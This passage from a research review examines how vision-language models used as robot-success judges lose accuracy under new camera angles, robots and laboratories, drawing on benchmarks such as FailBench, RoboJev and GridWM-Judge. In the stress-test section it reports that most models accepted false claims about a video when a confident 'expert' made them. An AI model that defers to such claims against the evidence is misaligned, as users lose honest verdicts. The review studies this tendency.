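Deng, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Space?*, tested the underlying skill more directly. They used pairs of photographs of real rooms. Between the two photographs, the camera moved around an object by roughly 15, 30, 45 or 60 degrees while keeping it in the middle of the frame. The model had to choose the correct description of the camera's movement from two options. Random guessing gives a macro-F1 of 0.50.

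GPT-5, the best model tested, scored 0.66 on one collection of rooms and 0.64 on another. Most other models scored close to chance. People scored 0.91 on a sample of 40 questions. A classical method scored 0.99 and 0.92. It uses a program called LoFTR to find matching points in the two pictures, then calculates the camera's movement from them with ordinary geometry.

The researchers also swapped the two pictures in 300 questions, which reverses the correct answer. GPT-5 reversed its answer only 59.7% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

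GPT-5 averaged 0.90 when the camera moved or turned in only one way, but it scored 0.46 on roll, where the camera turns clockwise or anticlockwise around its line of sight. Deng and colleagues suspect that models rely on how far things shift across the picture. Unlike a sideways movement, a roll doesn't produce a simple shift of that kind.

This skill may not matter much when a judge uses video from a single fixed camera. On older tests of where objects are within one picture, GPT-5 got 98.1% right, about the same as people. The skill matters more when the camera moves with the robot's wrist or when the judge has to combine views from several cameras.

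Newer models can do at least some of that combining. In the pairwise test by Liang and colleagues, GPT-6.1 Sol's macro-F1 was 0.635 with the main camera and 0.727 with three cameras together. The three-camera score was also 0.048 higher than when the model was asked about each camera separately and the majority answer was used, so it must have gained something from seeing the views together. When the models scored whole sequences, though, the majority vote did better than showing the views together for all four models in the comparison.

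### Surveillance views, rotated pictures and fisheye lenses

Benschop, Dauwels and van Gemert (2026), in *Assessing Situational and Spatial Awareness of VLMs with Synthetically Generated Video*, used a game engine to make four-second clips of two people in the street, viewed as if from a surveillance camera. This let them change one thing at a time. In one task, the two people either fought or did something harmless, such as dancing. In another, the attacker was either on the left or on the right. In the third, one person either walked in the same direction as the other or veered off by 30 degrees. The clips showed the street scene from three camera positions and in a zoomed view, and a fifth setting used a different background.

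The study tested four small open models with four to eight billion parameters. On the walking task, their average accuracy ranged from 48.8% to 57.3%, where chance is 50%. The best model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 56.2% from the left and middle cameras, 66.7% from the right and 46.9% with the zoom. We can learn little about cameras from these differences, because each view has only about 16 different clips, and a model that guessed would often score 12 points above or below 50%. The models were also already near chance, so an unusual view could hardly lower their accuracy.

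The attacker task is more informative. The models often kept choosing the same side. They made fewer mistakes when the person on the left wore red, the person on the right wore blue, and the prompt mentioned this. Benschop and colleagues conclude that many of the errors came from misinterpreting "left" and "right" rather than from failing to follow the motion. Naming objects by colour instead of position might therefore make a judge more reliable on footage from an unusual angle.

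Models also struggle with real surveillance footage. In *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?*, Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues (2026) asked models whether clips from two public collections, ShanghaiTech and CHAD, showed anything abnormal. Without extra training or guidance, the models strongly favoured "normal". They were usually right when they raised an alarm, but they missed so many abnormal events that the researchers doubt their practical use. For a monitor, these misses are false passes. The camera angle may be one cause, but such footage can also be noisy, and a cautious model may call anything ambiguous normal.

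*RotBench* (2025), which tested models on rotated photographs, is consistent with the poor result on roll. Models reliably recognised when a photograph was upright, and the stronger ones recognised when it was upside down, but none, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, could reliably tell a clockwise quarter turn from an anticlockwise one. However, a judge doesn't have to name the rotation, and it might still recognise a dropped cup in a sideways video. An operator who knows how the camera is mounted can also turn the video upright first.

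Fisheye footage, in which straight lines bend to fit a very wide view, is one of the few kinds there is good reason to call unfamiliar, because the internet images used for training come overwhelmingly from ordinary lenses (*From Perspective to Fisheye Depth Estimation and Open-Vocabulary Segmentation*, 2026). *VISTA* (2026) tested five small models by applying a fisheye distortion to the pictures in four sets of spatial and robotics questions. Average scores fell by 4.5% to 13.7% of their original value, with the smallest drop for Qwen3-VL-4B, from 0.522 to 0.498.

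The distortion lowered every model's score by 0.03 to 0.12 on Where2Place, which asks the model to point to a location in the picture. On EmbSpatial, which asks how objects are arranged, no model's score fell by more than 0.021. This difference makes sense if the distortion mainly shifts where things appear. If so, it might affect yes-or-no verdicts less than precise locations, although *VISTA* used still pictures and didn't ask for verdicts.

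Robot policies also do worse when cameras move. In Heo, Woo and colleagues' *AnyCamVLA* (2026), one policy's success rate was 92.4% after small shifts and 45.0% after large ones. This is only indirect evidence about judges, because they don't have to turn each picture into precise movements.

### Do more capable models lose less?

Changing the camera angle usually makes models less reliable, at least when they have to put things in order. In the *ProgressLM* test, rank correlation fell on cross-view questions, where the cameras don't match, by 43.5 points for Qwen2.5-VL-32B and by 10.5 for its successor of the same size, Qwen3-VL-32B. The 8-billion and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL lost about 20 points each. The smallest version, with two billion parameters, lost only 4.1 points, but it was poor at the task even with matching cameras, scoring 35.0. GPT-5 lost nothing. InternVL3.5-14B,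 an open model from another family, had the largest loss, 64.5 points. It fell from 24.2 to −40.3, which means it tended to put the cross-view pictures in reverse order.

Training a model to estimate progress also helps, even if the model is small. Zhang and colleagues trained one with three billion parameters, using tasks that didn't appear in the test. Its rank correlation fell by 4.7 points, from 93.5 to 88.8, while the same model without that training lost 14.1 points.

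The accuracy of the scores improved much less. Score error rose by 5.9 for GPT-5, 6.0 for Qwen3-VL-32B and 6.1 for Qwen3-VL-8B, and still by 4.9 for the small trained model. Some of the increase may reflect harder questions in the cross-view set. But it suggests that a strong judge could still rank attempts correctly from a new camera while its scores shift enough to cross a pass mark set for the old one.

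More capable models don't clearly lose less performance when the view hides part of the evidence. Among the models that Liang and colleagues tested on whole sequences, Claude Opus 5.5 lost 0.061 in macro-F1, while the weaker Claude Haiku 5.5 lost 0.024. Among OpenAI's models, the weaker GPT-6 Luna lost more (0.129) than GPT-6.1 Sol (0.068). Even on reduced views, Opus scored far higher than Haiku did on sufficient ones, so the better model is still the better choice, though the camera has to show the outcome.

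## How much accuracy is lost on new robots, laboratories and scenes?

A recording from a new laboratory often shows a new robot, new objects and a new camera position at once. In the most direct comparison, the balanced accuracy of RoboJev, a judge fine-tuned on robot recordings, fell 17 percentage points, from 95.2% on a type of robot it had trained on to 78.2% on robots and laboratories that were new to it. But GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, lost 15.5 points between the same two sets of recordings, so the second set is probably harder for reasons other than being new to RoboJev.

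### Fourteen sources, thirteen judges

FailBench, which Navasardyan and colleagues published in September 2026, compares judges across many more sources. It contains 2,197 attempts at robot tasks (1,176 failures and 1,021 successes) from 14 public collections, 12 real and two simulated. The researchers kept each collection's outcome labels, but inspected about a quarter of the recordings and replaced any recording whose label was wrong or ambiguous. About three quarters of the failures happened naturally, which is useful because a judge can sometimes spot a staged failure from traces of the staging.

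The test covered six general-purpose models, two trained for robot work in general, and five fine-tuned to detect robot failures. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with a mean balanced accuracy of 0.77, so it misjudged nearly one attempt in four. Gemma 4, an open model with 31 billion parameters, scored 0.75, and GPT-4o scored 0.69. None of the thirteen is a current frontier model (GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Gemini 3 Flash from 2025), so the best models available now may do better.

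As the near-equal averages for real and simulated recordings suggested, simulation made little difference. The two halves of the benchmark also ranked the judges almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.95. The differences between individual collections were far larger:

| What the recordings show | Attempts | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemma 4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six tasks with staged mistakes | 60 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
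| Moving items between bins | 80 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Picking, placing and pushing on a table | 139 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Robot policies tested in several laboratories | 100 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Stacking, inserting and folding with low-cost arms | 300 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Kitchen-style tasks with staged anomalies | 144 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Many skills, with a person steering the robot | 300 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
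| Assembling parts on a task board | 124 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

Some of these scores are imprecise. The bin collection has only 13 successes, so changing the verdict on one of them moves the balanced accuracy by almost four points. When the researchers reran Gemini 3 Flash with settings that reduce randomness, its score on the person-steered recordings rose from 0.60 to 0.66. Still, noise of this size can't explain a range from 0.60 to 0.90. Someone who tested Gemini only on the bins would badly overestimate how well it judges assembly.

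### Movement is easier to judge than contact

Navasardyan and colleagues conclude that accuracy depends more on what a judge has to see than on the robot or the type of task. Judges do well when the outcome is clear from which object moved and where, but badly when it depends on physical contact, such as whether a gripper has closed on an object. On the assembly recordings, the thirteen judges averaged 0.52, close to chance, and none scored above 0.60 in the main test.

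The benchmark offers some support for the claim about robots. Gemini scored 0.89 on the bin task and 0.60 on the assembly task, although a Franka arm performs both. However, the researchers didn't label every recording by the kind of evidence it required. They distinguished between kinds of evidence after inspecting a small share of the errors, and they say this inspection doesn't support statistical claims. Assembly may also be hard because the parts are small or because the judge lacks information about how the board should look. The researchers tried several fixes, and one of them, cropping the video to the important area, raised Gemini's mean score by only 2.3 points.

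The same inspection suggested a bias towards "success" when the footage was ambiguous. Most of the evidence for this bias comes from Gemma 4's written reasoning. In one recording, the robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl and the apple never appears again, but Gemma's reasoning describes it as clearly visible inside the bowl. In another, which Gemma also judged a success, grapes seem to be between the gripper's jaws from one camera, but two other cameras show them still on the table.

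One collection consists of 30 failures and no successes. Gemini wrongly passed 18 of the failures in the first run and 13 in the second. These errors are serious, but without any successes for comparison we can't tell whether Gemini is biased towards passing videos or can't see what happened in them. Two of the specialised detectors leaned the other way, labelling almost everything a failure.

Gemma's reasoning averaged 1,868 characters when its verdict was wrong and 1,464 when it was right, so its errors don't seem to come from thinking too briefly about the difficult recordings. Navasardyan and colleagues also say that more reasoning effort doesn't reduce the bias, but this doesn't follow from the lengths alone, because a hard recording could cause both longer reasoning and a wrong verdict. To test the claim, they would have to give the model the same recordings with different amounts of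 reasoning.

### Training on robot recordings

In FailBench, all five detectors trained specifically on robot failures scored lower than the general models they were built from, when given the same prompt and frames. The difference ranged from 0.002 to 0.088.

Training made Guardian, a specialised detector, much better than its base model, InternVL3-8B, on familiar sources and slightly worse elsewhere. Guardian averaged about 0.80 on the two collections made by its own developers, while the base model averaged 0.57. On the other eleven collections, Guardian scored 0.596 and the base model 0.639.

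The developers of another detector, RoboFAC-7B, reported an accuracy of 80.6% on real recordings, but 79.7% of those recordings were failures, so answering "failure" every time would have scored almost as well. On a balanced sample from the same collection, it recognised all 30 failures but only two of the 30 successes. Its balanced accuracy was 0.53, and guessing would give 0.5, so it had little ability to lose on unfamiliar footage.

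RoboJev is a much stronger judge. Chen released it in October 2026 after fine-tuning JEV-27B-VL, a general model, on 52,598 recordings. The familiar test set contains 268 attempts by the SO-101, a low-cost robot arm, in the same physical environment as some of the training recordings. The unfamiliar set contains 459 attempts from eight domains, each a different combination of features such as laboratory, robot and camera view. One domain supplies 218 of the 459 attempts, so the average depends heavily on that domain.

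| Judge | Frames from main camera | Balanced accuracy, SO-101 | Balanced accuracy, unseen domains | AUROC, unseen domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | 10 | 95.2% | 78.2% | 0.890 |
| JEV-27B-VL, before robot training | 10 | 88.1% | 79.4% | 0.900 |
| JEV-27B-VL, before robot training | 4 | 87.7% | 77.4% | 0.880 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 93.3% | 77.8% | 0.862 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | 92.8% | 79.1% | 0.865 |
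| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 91.9% | 73.9% | 0.861 |

About half of RoboJev's 17-point loss also appears in the base model, which lost 8.7 points between the two sets when given the same ten frames. Robot training accounts for the rest, adding 7.1 points on the SO-101 and taking away 1.2 on the unseen domains, though the 1.2-point difference could easily be chance. RoboJev's steeper drop therefore comes mainly from a gain on the familiar robot that didn't carry over, and only slightly, if at all, from worse judgment elsewhere.

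Training did damage a smaller version with four billion parameters. Chen scaled the changes that fine-tuning had made to its weights and tested the model at four strengths. A strength of 0 would leave the original model, and 1 applies the changes in full.

| Strength of robot training | Balanced accuracy, SO-101 | Balanced accuracy, unseen domains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 84.0% | 72.6% |
| 0.50 | 86.8% | 69.0% |
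| 0.75 | 89.3% | 64.1% |
| 1.00 | 89.1% | 61.4% |

The recordings and labels are the same at every strength, so harder tasks and noisier labels can't explain why accuracy fell in the right-hand column. AUROC also fell, from 0.820 to 0.750, so a badly placed threshold can't be the whole explanation. This is some of the clearest evidence that a judge can become less reliable on unfamiliar recordings while improving on familiar ones.

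The larger RoboJev may have avoided this partly because Chen penalised it during training for moving away from the base model's answers on some of the data. Its AUROC on the unseen domains was 0.890, compared with 0.847 for a version trained without the penalty, though Chen trained each version only once.

### Newer general-purpose models

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are much newer than the judges in FailBench, although their developers have since released later models. Both did well on the SO-101 without the robot training that RoboJev received, but they lost 15.5 and 18.0 points, respectively, on the unseen domains.

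The comparison with RoboJev isn't quite fair, because RoboJev received ten frames from the main camera and the newer models received four. On the SO-101, RoboJev also received the final frames from two other cameras. As a rough guide to the effect of frame count, JEV-27B-VL's balanced accuracy on the unseen domains was two points higher with ten frames than with four, although the prompt wording also changed. With a similar gain, Astra would slightly outscore RoboJev on those domains but still score far below its own SO-101 result.

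Claude Opus 5.5 scored almost four points below Astra on the unseen domains, yet the two had nearly the same AUROC, 0.861 and 0.862. The gap therefore probably comes from where Opus's scores fell relative to the fixed threshold of 0.5. A user could adjust that threshold with some labelled recordings from the new laboratory.

Accuracy doesn't always fall much on a new set-up. Chen had one person label 200 community videos, each from a different public dataset, and removed every dataset by the same owners from RoboJev's training data. On the 135 videos with a clear outcome, RoboJev judged 93.3% correctly, GPT-6 Astra 92.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 94.1%, which are differences of one or two videos.

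Leaving out the ambiguous videos made this test easier, and RoboJev had trained on videos from other people in the same community. But the result suggests that recent models can accurately judge recordings from many set-ups when the outcome is clear.

FailBench, by Navasardyan and colleagues, provides another hint that clarity matters. They drew on the same collection of unseen domains as Chen but selected recordings more strictly. They removed partly successful attempts, duplicate wrist-camera videos and a set-up with a moving camera, and they reviewed the labels themselves. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.83 on their 120 recordings, while GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, scored 0.78 on Chen's 459. Gemini also saw much more of each video, so the selection isn't the only possible reason for its higher score. Still, the size of the loss on "unseen domains" clearly depends on which recordings the researchers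 keep.

### Calibration on unfamiliar recordings

RoboJev's probabilities, like its verdicts, were less accurate on the unseen domains. Its calibration error was 0.148 there, compared with 0.032 on the SO-101, and its estimated probability of success was most often too low. With a pass mark of 0.5, such underestimates cause some successes to be marked as failures.

RoboJev calculates the probability of success, p, from the scores that the model gives to the tokens "true" and "false":

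p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(z_true − z_false) / T))

Here z is a token's score before the model converts it into a probability, and T is the temperature. A higher T brings every probability closer to 50%. Chen chose T = 0.9 because the resulting probabilities best fit a separate set of labelled recordings.

A single temperature can correct a judge that is generally too confident or too cautious, but not one that becomes more pessimistic in a new laboratory. Suppose the temperature is 1 and unfamiliar footage lowers each attempt's difference between the two scores by 1. An attempt that should have a 73% chance of success would then get 50%, and one that should have 50% would get 27%. The probabilities would be too low, but AUROC wouldn't change because the attempts would stay in the same order.

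Some of RoboJev's pessimism may have a simpler cause, which is that successes made up 41% of the SO-101 recordings but 57% of those from the unseen domains. A judge calibrated for the first success rate will tend to give probabilities that are too low at the second, even if it distinguishes successes from failures equally well. By Bayes' rule, an attempt it rated at 50% should be rated at 65%. The correction would be much smaller for attempts the judge was nearly sure about, so the change in success rate probably doesn't explain the whole error. On the community videos, 44% of which were successes, RoboJev's calibration error was only 0.027. That fits this explanation, but those videos were also clearer, which may also have kept the error low.

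The judge Robometer shows how much accuracy at ranking and accuracy at verdicts can differ. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (*ROBOMETER*, 2026) trained it on more than a million recordings from 21 types of robot. They then measured how closely its scores for the frames of a successful attempt correlated with the times of those frames. The correlation was 0.92 on familiar sources and 0.94 on unseen ones, so Robometer lost no accuracy by this measure. Most of the other judges they tested also did at least as well on unseen recordings as on familiar ones.

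In a harder test, Robometer had to rank failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. Its Kendall correlation on the unseen recordings was 0.64. This is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so if there were no ties, Robometer ordered 82% of pairs correctly. The researchers didn't calculate the correlation for familiar sources, where the only failures were simulated, so we can't use it to tell whether Robometer was less accurate on the unseen recordings.

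When Chen tested Robometer on recordings from the same unseen collection, its AUROC was 0.818, but its balanced accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 was only 59.8%.

### Hard for one judge, easy for another

If some collections were simply difficult or badly labelled, every judge should struggle with them. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, found that the difficult collections vary from judge to judge. They tested 22 models on 2,831 recordings of real robots of 14 types. Each model had to score the final result from 1, for no progress, to 5, for a perfect result. The researchers measured the mean absolute error,

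MAE = (1/N) Σ |r̂ᵢ − rᵢ|,

where r̂ᵢ is the model's score for recording i, rᵢ is the correct score and N is the number of recordings. For comparison, a model that always answered 3 would have an error of 1.2 if the correct scores were evenly spread.

GPT-5 had an overall error of 0.81 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.85. On one collection of a Franka arm picking and stacking objects, filmed from the robot's own viewpoint, GPT-5's error was 1.17 and Gemini's was 0.40, the lowest of any model. Given Gemini's low error, the footage must show most of what a judge needs, and the labels can't be too noisy. GPT-5's higher error must have had another cause, such as unfamiliarity with that kind of view or a different standard for a score of 3.

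Both models' errors varied widely. GPT-5's error was 0.28 on a Franka arm setting a table and making coffee, but 1.37 on a two-armed PR2 robot moving objects on a table. Gemini's error reached 1.49 on a collection in which a robot pushes and turns objects without grasping them. Lee and colleagues changed robots, scenes and viewpoints together, so we can't tell which change mattered most. Both models are from 2025, so we also can't tell whether current models vary as much.

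Many of the failures in this test are also artificial. The researchers made them by cutting successful recordings short or pairing them with a different instruction, and they used GPT-5 mini to help write and check the examples. People verified the final labels, but GPT-5 mini could still have had an advantage on examples that had passed its own checks. Its error was 0.69, lower than that of the larger GPT-5.

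The best model overall was RoboReward 8B, which Lee and colleagues had trained on the same kinds of data. Its error was 0.67, compared with 0.89 for its base model. In FailBench, however, it did worse than the base model, averaging 0.62 against 0.68. The two tied at 0.71 even on 100 recordings from its developers' own benchmark. More accurate scores on a five-point scale don't necessarily improve pass-or-fail verdicts, because many of the corrections may not move a score across the pass mark.

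### Harder tasks and noisier labels

A judge can also fail on familiar recordings. In *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested Robometer and Qwen3-VL on about 10,000 recordings from each of four groups of tasks in the LIBERO simulator. Robometer had trained on recordings from all four groups. Its F1 score for recognising success was 0.95 on the group that varies the objects and 0.13 on the group that varies the goals. Qwen3-VL scored 0.91 and 0.35 on the same two groups, even though the researchers used a larger version of it for the second.

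Both groups used the same simulator, so unfamiliar rendering can't explain this collapse. Unfamiliar tasks are also an unlikely reason, given Robometer's training. On the varied goals, Qwen3-VL recognised only 24.5% of the successes, the opposite of the bias that Navasardyan and colleagues saw in Gemma. The researchers had made Qwen3-VL strict by telling it to be "highly rigorous" and counting a success only if at least four of five answers agreed, but the same rule worked well for the varied objects.

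In Robometer's own test on a real Franka arm in new scenes, performance also varied by task. Its F1 score for detecting failures averaged 0.81 over seven tasks, but was 0.94 for moving a banana and 0.58 for folding a towel.

Labels also cause some apparent errors. One FailBench collection marks an attempt as a failure if any frame shows an anomaly. If the robot drops a spoon, picks it up and finishes the task, a judge that answers "success" may be right about the outcome and still be marked wrong. Navasardyan and colleagues found no record that anyone had verified the original labels for the unseen domains that Chen used.

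Even a modest share of wrong labels can look like a large loss of accuracy. If a share e of the labels in a balanced set is wrong at random, a judge with a true balanced accuracy of A will appear to have

A − e(2A − 1).

If 10% of the labels were wrong, a judge that is actually 95% accurate would score 86%. That 9-point drop would account for about half of RoboJev's 17-point loss, but Chen gives no error rate for these labels, so label errors could explain much less of the loss.

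## Why do the errors arise?

A judge can go wrong in at least four ways. Its image encoder may fail to capture the detail that the verdict depends on. The encoder may capture that detail, but the language model may rely on patterns learned in training instead. The judge may recognise the objects but not what happens to them. And when it fails to identify what happened, it may give a default verdict.

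All four also happen on familiar footage, although unfamiliar footage can make them worse. The only known cause that depends on unfamiliarity itself is the absence of the footage's visual style from the training data. The best evidence for it comes from CLIP and still images, not from current judges.

### Never captured, or captured and ignored?

In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the details a model fails to take in from those it ignores. They gave five tests to 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-nano and several Qwen models. Two tests check whether a model takes in the visual information. In one, it has to identify how the camera moved, and in the other it has to piece together a scene from frames that each show only a quarter of it. The other three check whether a model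 relies on the video when a confident user contradicts what the video shows, when the question hints at an answer, or when events happen in an unnatural order.

The researchers also used linear probes to study the internals of one small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict one fact from the vectors at one stage of a model. If it succeeds, that stage must contain the fact in an easily readable form.

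| Stage of the model | Is the video running forwards or backwards? (chance 50%) | How did the camera move? (chance 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | 73.1% | 39.3% |
| Early language-model layers | 66–68% | 32–37% |
| Late language-model layers | 51–53% | 32–37% |

Sethuraman and colleagues conclude that the encoder captures the direction of time, but the later layers override it with expectations about how events normally unfold. They argue that the encoder never properly captures camera movement. This difference matters because changes to the language model can't recover a detail that the encoder has lost.

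Neither conclusion is certain. A model that didn't use the direction of time might also stop encoding it, even if no expectation overrode it. In a later version of the paper, Sethuraman and colleagues note that they probed the encoder and the language model with different inputs, so only the drop within the language model is a fair comparison. For camera movement, 39.3% is well above chance, and a linear probe can miss information the model stores in a more complicated form.

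The models' answers show that they struggle with both kinds of visual information. They identified the camera's movement 10% to 20% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed among six options, while people identified it 98% of the time. When each frame showed only a quarter of the scene, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 74% to 8% and GPT-5-nano's from 57% to 19%, while people kept more than 92% of their correct answers. The models could decline to answer, so some of the lost answers may be refusals rather than mistakes. The task is artificial, but a judge faces a milder version of it whenever a robot's arm hides different parts of an object at different moments.

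### When the prompt gives the answer away

One of the tests uses cooking videos, which are about as familiar as footage gets. A leading prompt lists the steps for making an omelette, ending with "serve", and then asks for the last action in the video. The researchers compared the probabilities that Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave to each possible next token w when it received the real video, P(w), and when it received random noise, Q(w). They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

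D = Σ P(w) log(P(w) / Q(w)),

which is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical. It was 1.98 with a neutral question and 0.10 with a leading one. The model would therefore have given almost the same answer to the omelette question without the video.

An early abstract attributes this result to "several models", but the detailed measurement covers only Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Answers based on the prompt are often right, because most cooking videos follow the recipe. They go wrong when events don't go as expected, as when a robot fails.

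Larger models also gave answers that the video didn't support. When every frame was black, Gemini 2.5 Pro responded correctly only 8.5% of the time, for example by pointing out that the video was blank. The six models in this test gave the answer that the text made most plausible in 56% to 70% of their errors.

In another test, a supposed expert makes a false claim about a video and asks whether it is true. People rejected 89.6% of these claims and Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 78.9%, but the other ten models rejected 26% to 48%. A model that guessed at random would reject about half, so those ten must lean towards agreeing. Instruction tuning, the training that makes a model follow requests, seems to strengthen this tendency. Qwen2-VL-7B rejected 37.8% of the claims before instruction tuning and 29.1% after.

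Prompts for judges don't usually contain false claims from experts, but some have a similar form. TOPReward's prompt, for example, contains a claim of success, and the model has to judge whether it is true.

### Recognising objects without following events

Models are much better at noticing a strange object than a strange sequence of events. Sethuraman and colleagues altered videos of everyday activities at home, changing either the picture, for example by inserting an object, or the timing, by shuffling frames and cutting out several seconds. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 91.3% of the picture changes but only 30.6% of the timing changes, while people identified 93% and 97%, respectively. ViSTa similarly found that older models recognised objects well but struggled with sequences of actions.

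A larger model didn't necessarily do better on timing. Qwen2.5-VL's score for changes to the picture rose from 19.3% with seven billion parameters to 56.2% with 72 billion, while its score for timing stayed at about 3%. Some of these misses may be less serious than they look, because cuts are normal in edited web videos, so a model may not label one an anomaly.

Older models also tended to describe unfinished actions as complete. *How Good is my Video-LMM?* (Khattak, Naeem and colleagues) tested 11 models from the GPT-4o generation and earlier on a benchmark called CVRR-ES. In one clip, a man places his foot beside a football and the video stops. Video-LLaVA, an open model, described him kicking the ball. A judge that made this error would pass a robot that stopped just short of its goal. GPT-4o was much less prone to it, answering 77.7% of the questions about partial actions correctly, compared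 with 13.6% for Video-LLaVA.

### The same actions with a different outcome

The tests so far mostly ask for descriptions or answers to questions. Zhang and colleagues, who also made the changes of style and noise in grid worlds described earlier, tested success verdicts directly. Their benchmark, GridWM-Judge, rests on a principle they call state-conditional invariance, which they write as

ŷ ⟂ φ | s.

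Here ŷ is the judge's verdict, s is what happened, and φ is how the recording presents it, including its style, the order of the frames and the wording of the prompt. The formula means that when the same thing happens, the verdict should not depend on how it is presented. A judge that always answers "failure" would satisfy this condition, so the researchers also require the verdict to change when the outcome does.

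To test that, the researchers made pairs of recordings. In one of the grid worlds, an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square. A planning program first produces a successful run. The researchers then change something at the start, such as the position of the goal, and replay the same actions, which now fail. The simulator confirms both outcomes. They show the judge key frames from one run at a time, along with a separate successful run from which it must infer the task.

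Their main measure is paired discrimination, the share of pairs in which the judge both accepts the success and rejects the matching failure. A judge that always gives the same verdict scores 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25. These are the results for 432 pairs:

| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures rejected | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.972 | 0.637 | 0.613 |
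| GPT-5.4 | 0.720 | 0.530 | 0.322 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.113 | 0.933 | 0.088 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

If GPT-5.4's two verdicts in each pair were unrelated, its paired discrimination would be 0.720 × 0.530 = 0.38. It scored lower, which means it tended to give both runs the same verdict. It was probably reacting partly to what the two runs had in common, such as the grid layout, instead of to the outcome.

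To check how much of the problem came from reading the frames, the researchers then replaced the frames in 98 pairs with written data about the state of the grid, leaving out the goal and the outcome. GPT-5.4's paired discrimination rose from 0.469 to 0.765, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 0.602 to 0.929. This change eliminated more than half of GPT-5.4's errors on pairs and about four fifths of Gemini's.

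This suggests that a large share of the errors come from misreading the pictures, though the written data may have helped in other ways. It included only selected facts, so the models no longer had to decide what to look at. It also made the task clearer. GPT-5.4 identified the exact objective 90.5% of the time from the data, compared with 40.5% from the pictures. The pairs also came from only nine environments, and when Zhang and colleagues allowed for differences between them, the confidence interval for GPT-5.4's improvement included zero.

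A simpler test also points to errors in reading the images. Given a single frame, GPT-5.4 located the agent correctly 90% of the time but identified what was directly in front of the agent only 44% of the time. Such a mistake could easily change the verdict when the question is whether the agent reached a door or stopped one square away.

The models were also poor at predicting what an action would do. Ten models were given a frame and an action, and chose the next frame from four options. They were right 17% to 28% of the time, while random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Hiding the action or replacing it with a wrong one made little difference, but we can learn almost nothing from this because accuracy was already near chance and could hardly fall.

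### Did the presentation matter?

None of the 180 comparisons of presentation was significant, but this is weak evidence that presentation has no effect, because the test could detect only very large effects. Each comparison covered 18 matched recordings on average. After correction for 180 comparisons, a comparison of that size would have been significant only if at least 13 of the 18 verdicts had changed, all from right to wrong or all from wrong to right.

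The combined totals, which cover 1,080 matched recordings for each kind of change, are more informative. Adding noise made 59 correct verdicts wrong and 75 wrong verdicts correct, while changing the style made 46 wrong and 55 correct. There is no sign that these changes did harm overall, though they were mild adjustments to things like colour and sharpness. Showing the frames in reverse order made 136 correct verdicts wrong and corrected 92, a net loss of about four percentage points. This again suggests that the order of events causes more trouble than their appearance.

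Zhang and colleagues also extended the benchmark to two three-dimensional simulators, MiniWorld, which shows simple rooms from the agent's viewpoint, and Habitat, which shows furnished homes. On 100 pairs from Habitat, Gemini 3 Flash's paired discrimination was 0.20 with a successful example run and 0.47 without one. GPT-5.4 scored 0.16 and 0.23. These scores aren't directly comparable with those from the grid worlds because the tasks differ. But the judges still performed poorly in scenes that look much more like photographs, so the grids' crude graphics can't be the only reason for the errors.

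### Default verdicts

Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected almost everything in the grid worlds, while Qwen3-32B accepted everything. A default like this can hide information the model has. Asking Claude for a structured verdict instead of a direct answer raised its paired discrimination from 0.224 to 0.541 on the same images. It accepted far more successes (0.694, up from 0.255) and rejected slightly fewer failures (0.816, down from 0.939).

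However, changing a model's tendency to accept or reject videos doesn't always improve its judgment. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 for a structured rationale, the share of successes it accepted fell from 0.827 to 0.449, and the share of failures it rejected rose from 0.541 to 0.878. Its paired discrimination was almost unchanged, at 0.398 compared with 0.367.

A weak judge can also look reliable because it defaults to the same verdict. An earlier workshop paper, *GridWM-Judge*, tested 13 models and found that the weaker ones gave nearly constant verdicts. The stronger ones tracked events better, but their verdicts changed more easily when only the presentation changed. Consistent verdicts are therefore weak evidence that a judge is accurate.

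A simple model shows how a default combines with missing information. Suppose a judge detects the deciding fact in a share k of recordings, and otherwise answers "success" with probability d. It then judges k + (1 − k)d of the successes correctly and k + (1 − k)(1 − d) of the failures. Its balanced accuracy is

(1 + k) / 2,

which doesn't depend on d. The default decides which kind of error the judge makes, and k decides how many it makes in total when successes and failures are equally common.

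For example, suppose a judge detects the deciding fact in 80% of familiar recordings and says "success" 90% of the time when it doesn't. It wrongly passes 18% of failures. If it detects the fact in only 50% of unfamiliar recordings, it wrongly passes 45% of failures, even with the same default. False alarms, where it marks a success as a failure, rise only from 2% to 5%. A bias towards "success" on ambiguous footage, which FailBench suggests as a possible cause, would therefore produce more wrong passes where the footage is harder to read. With a default like Claude's, the extra errors would mostly be false alarms.

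### Are unusual events harder?

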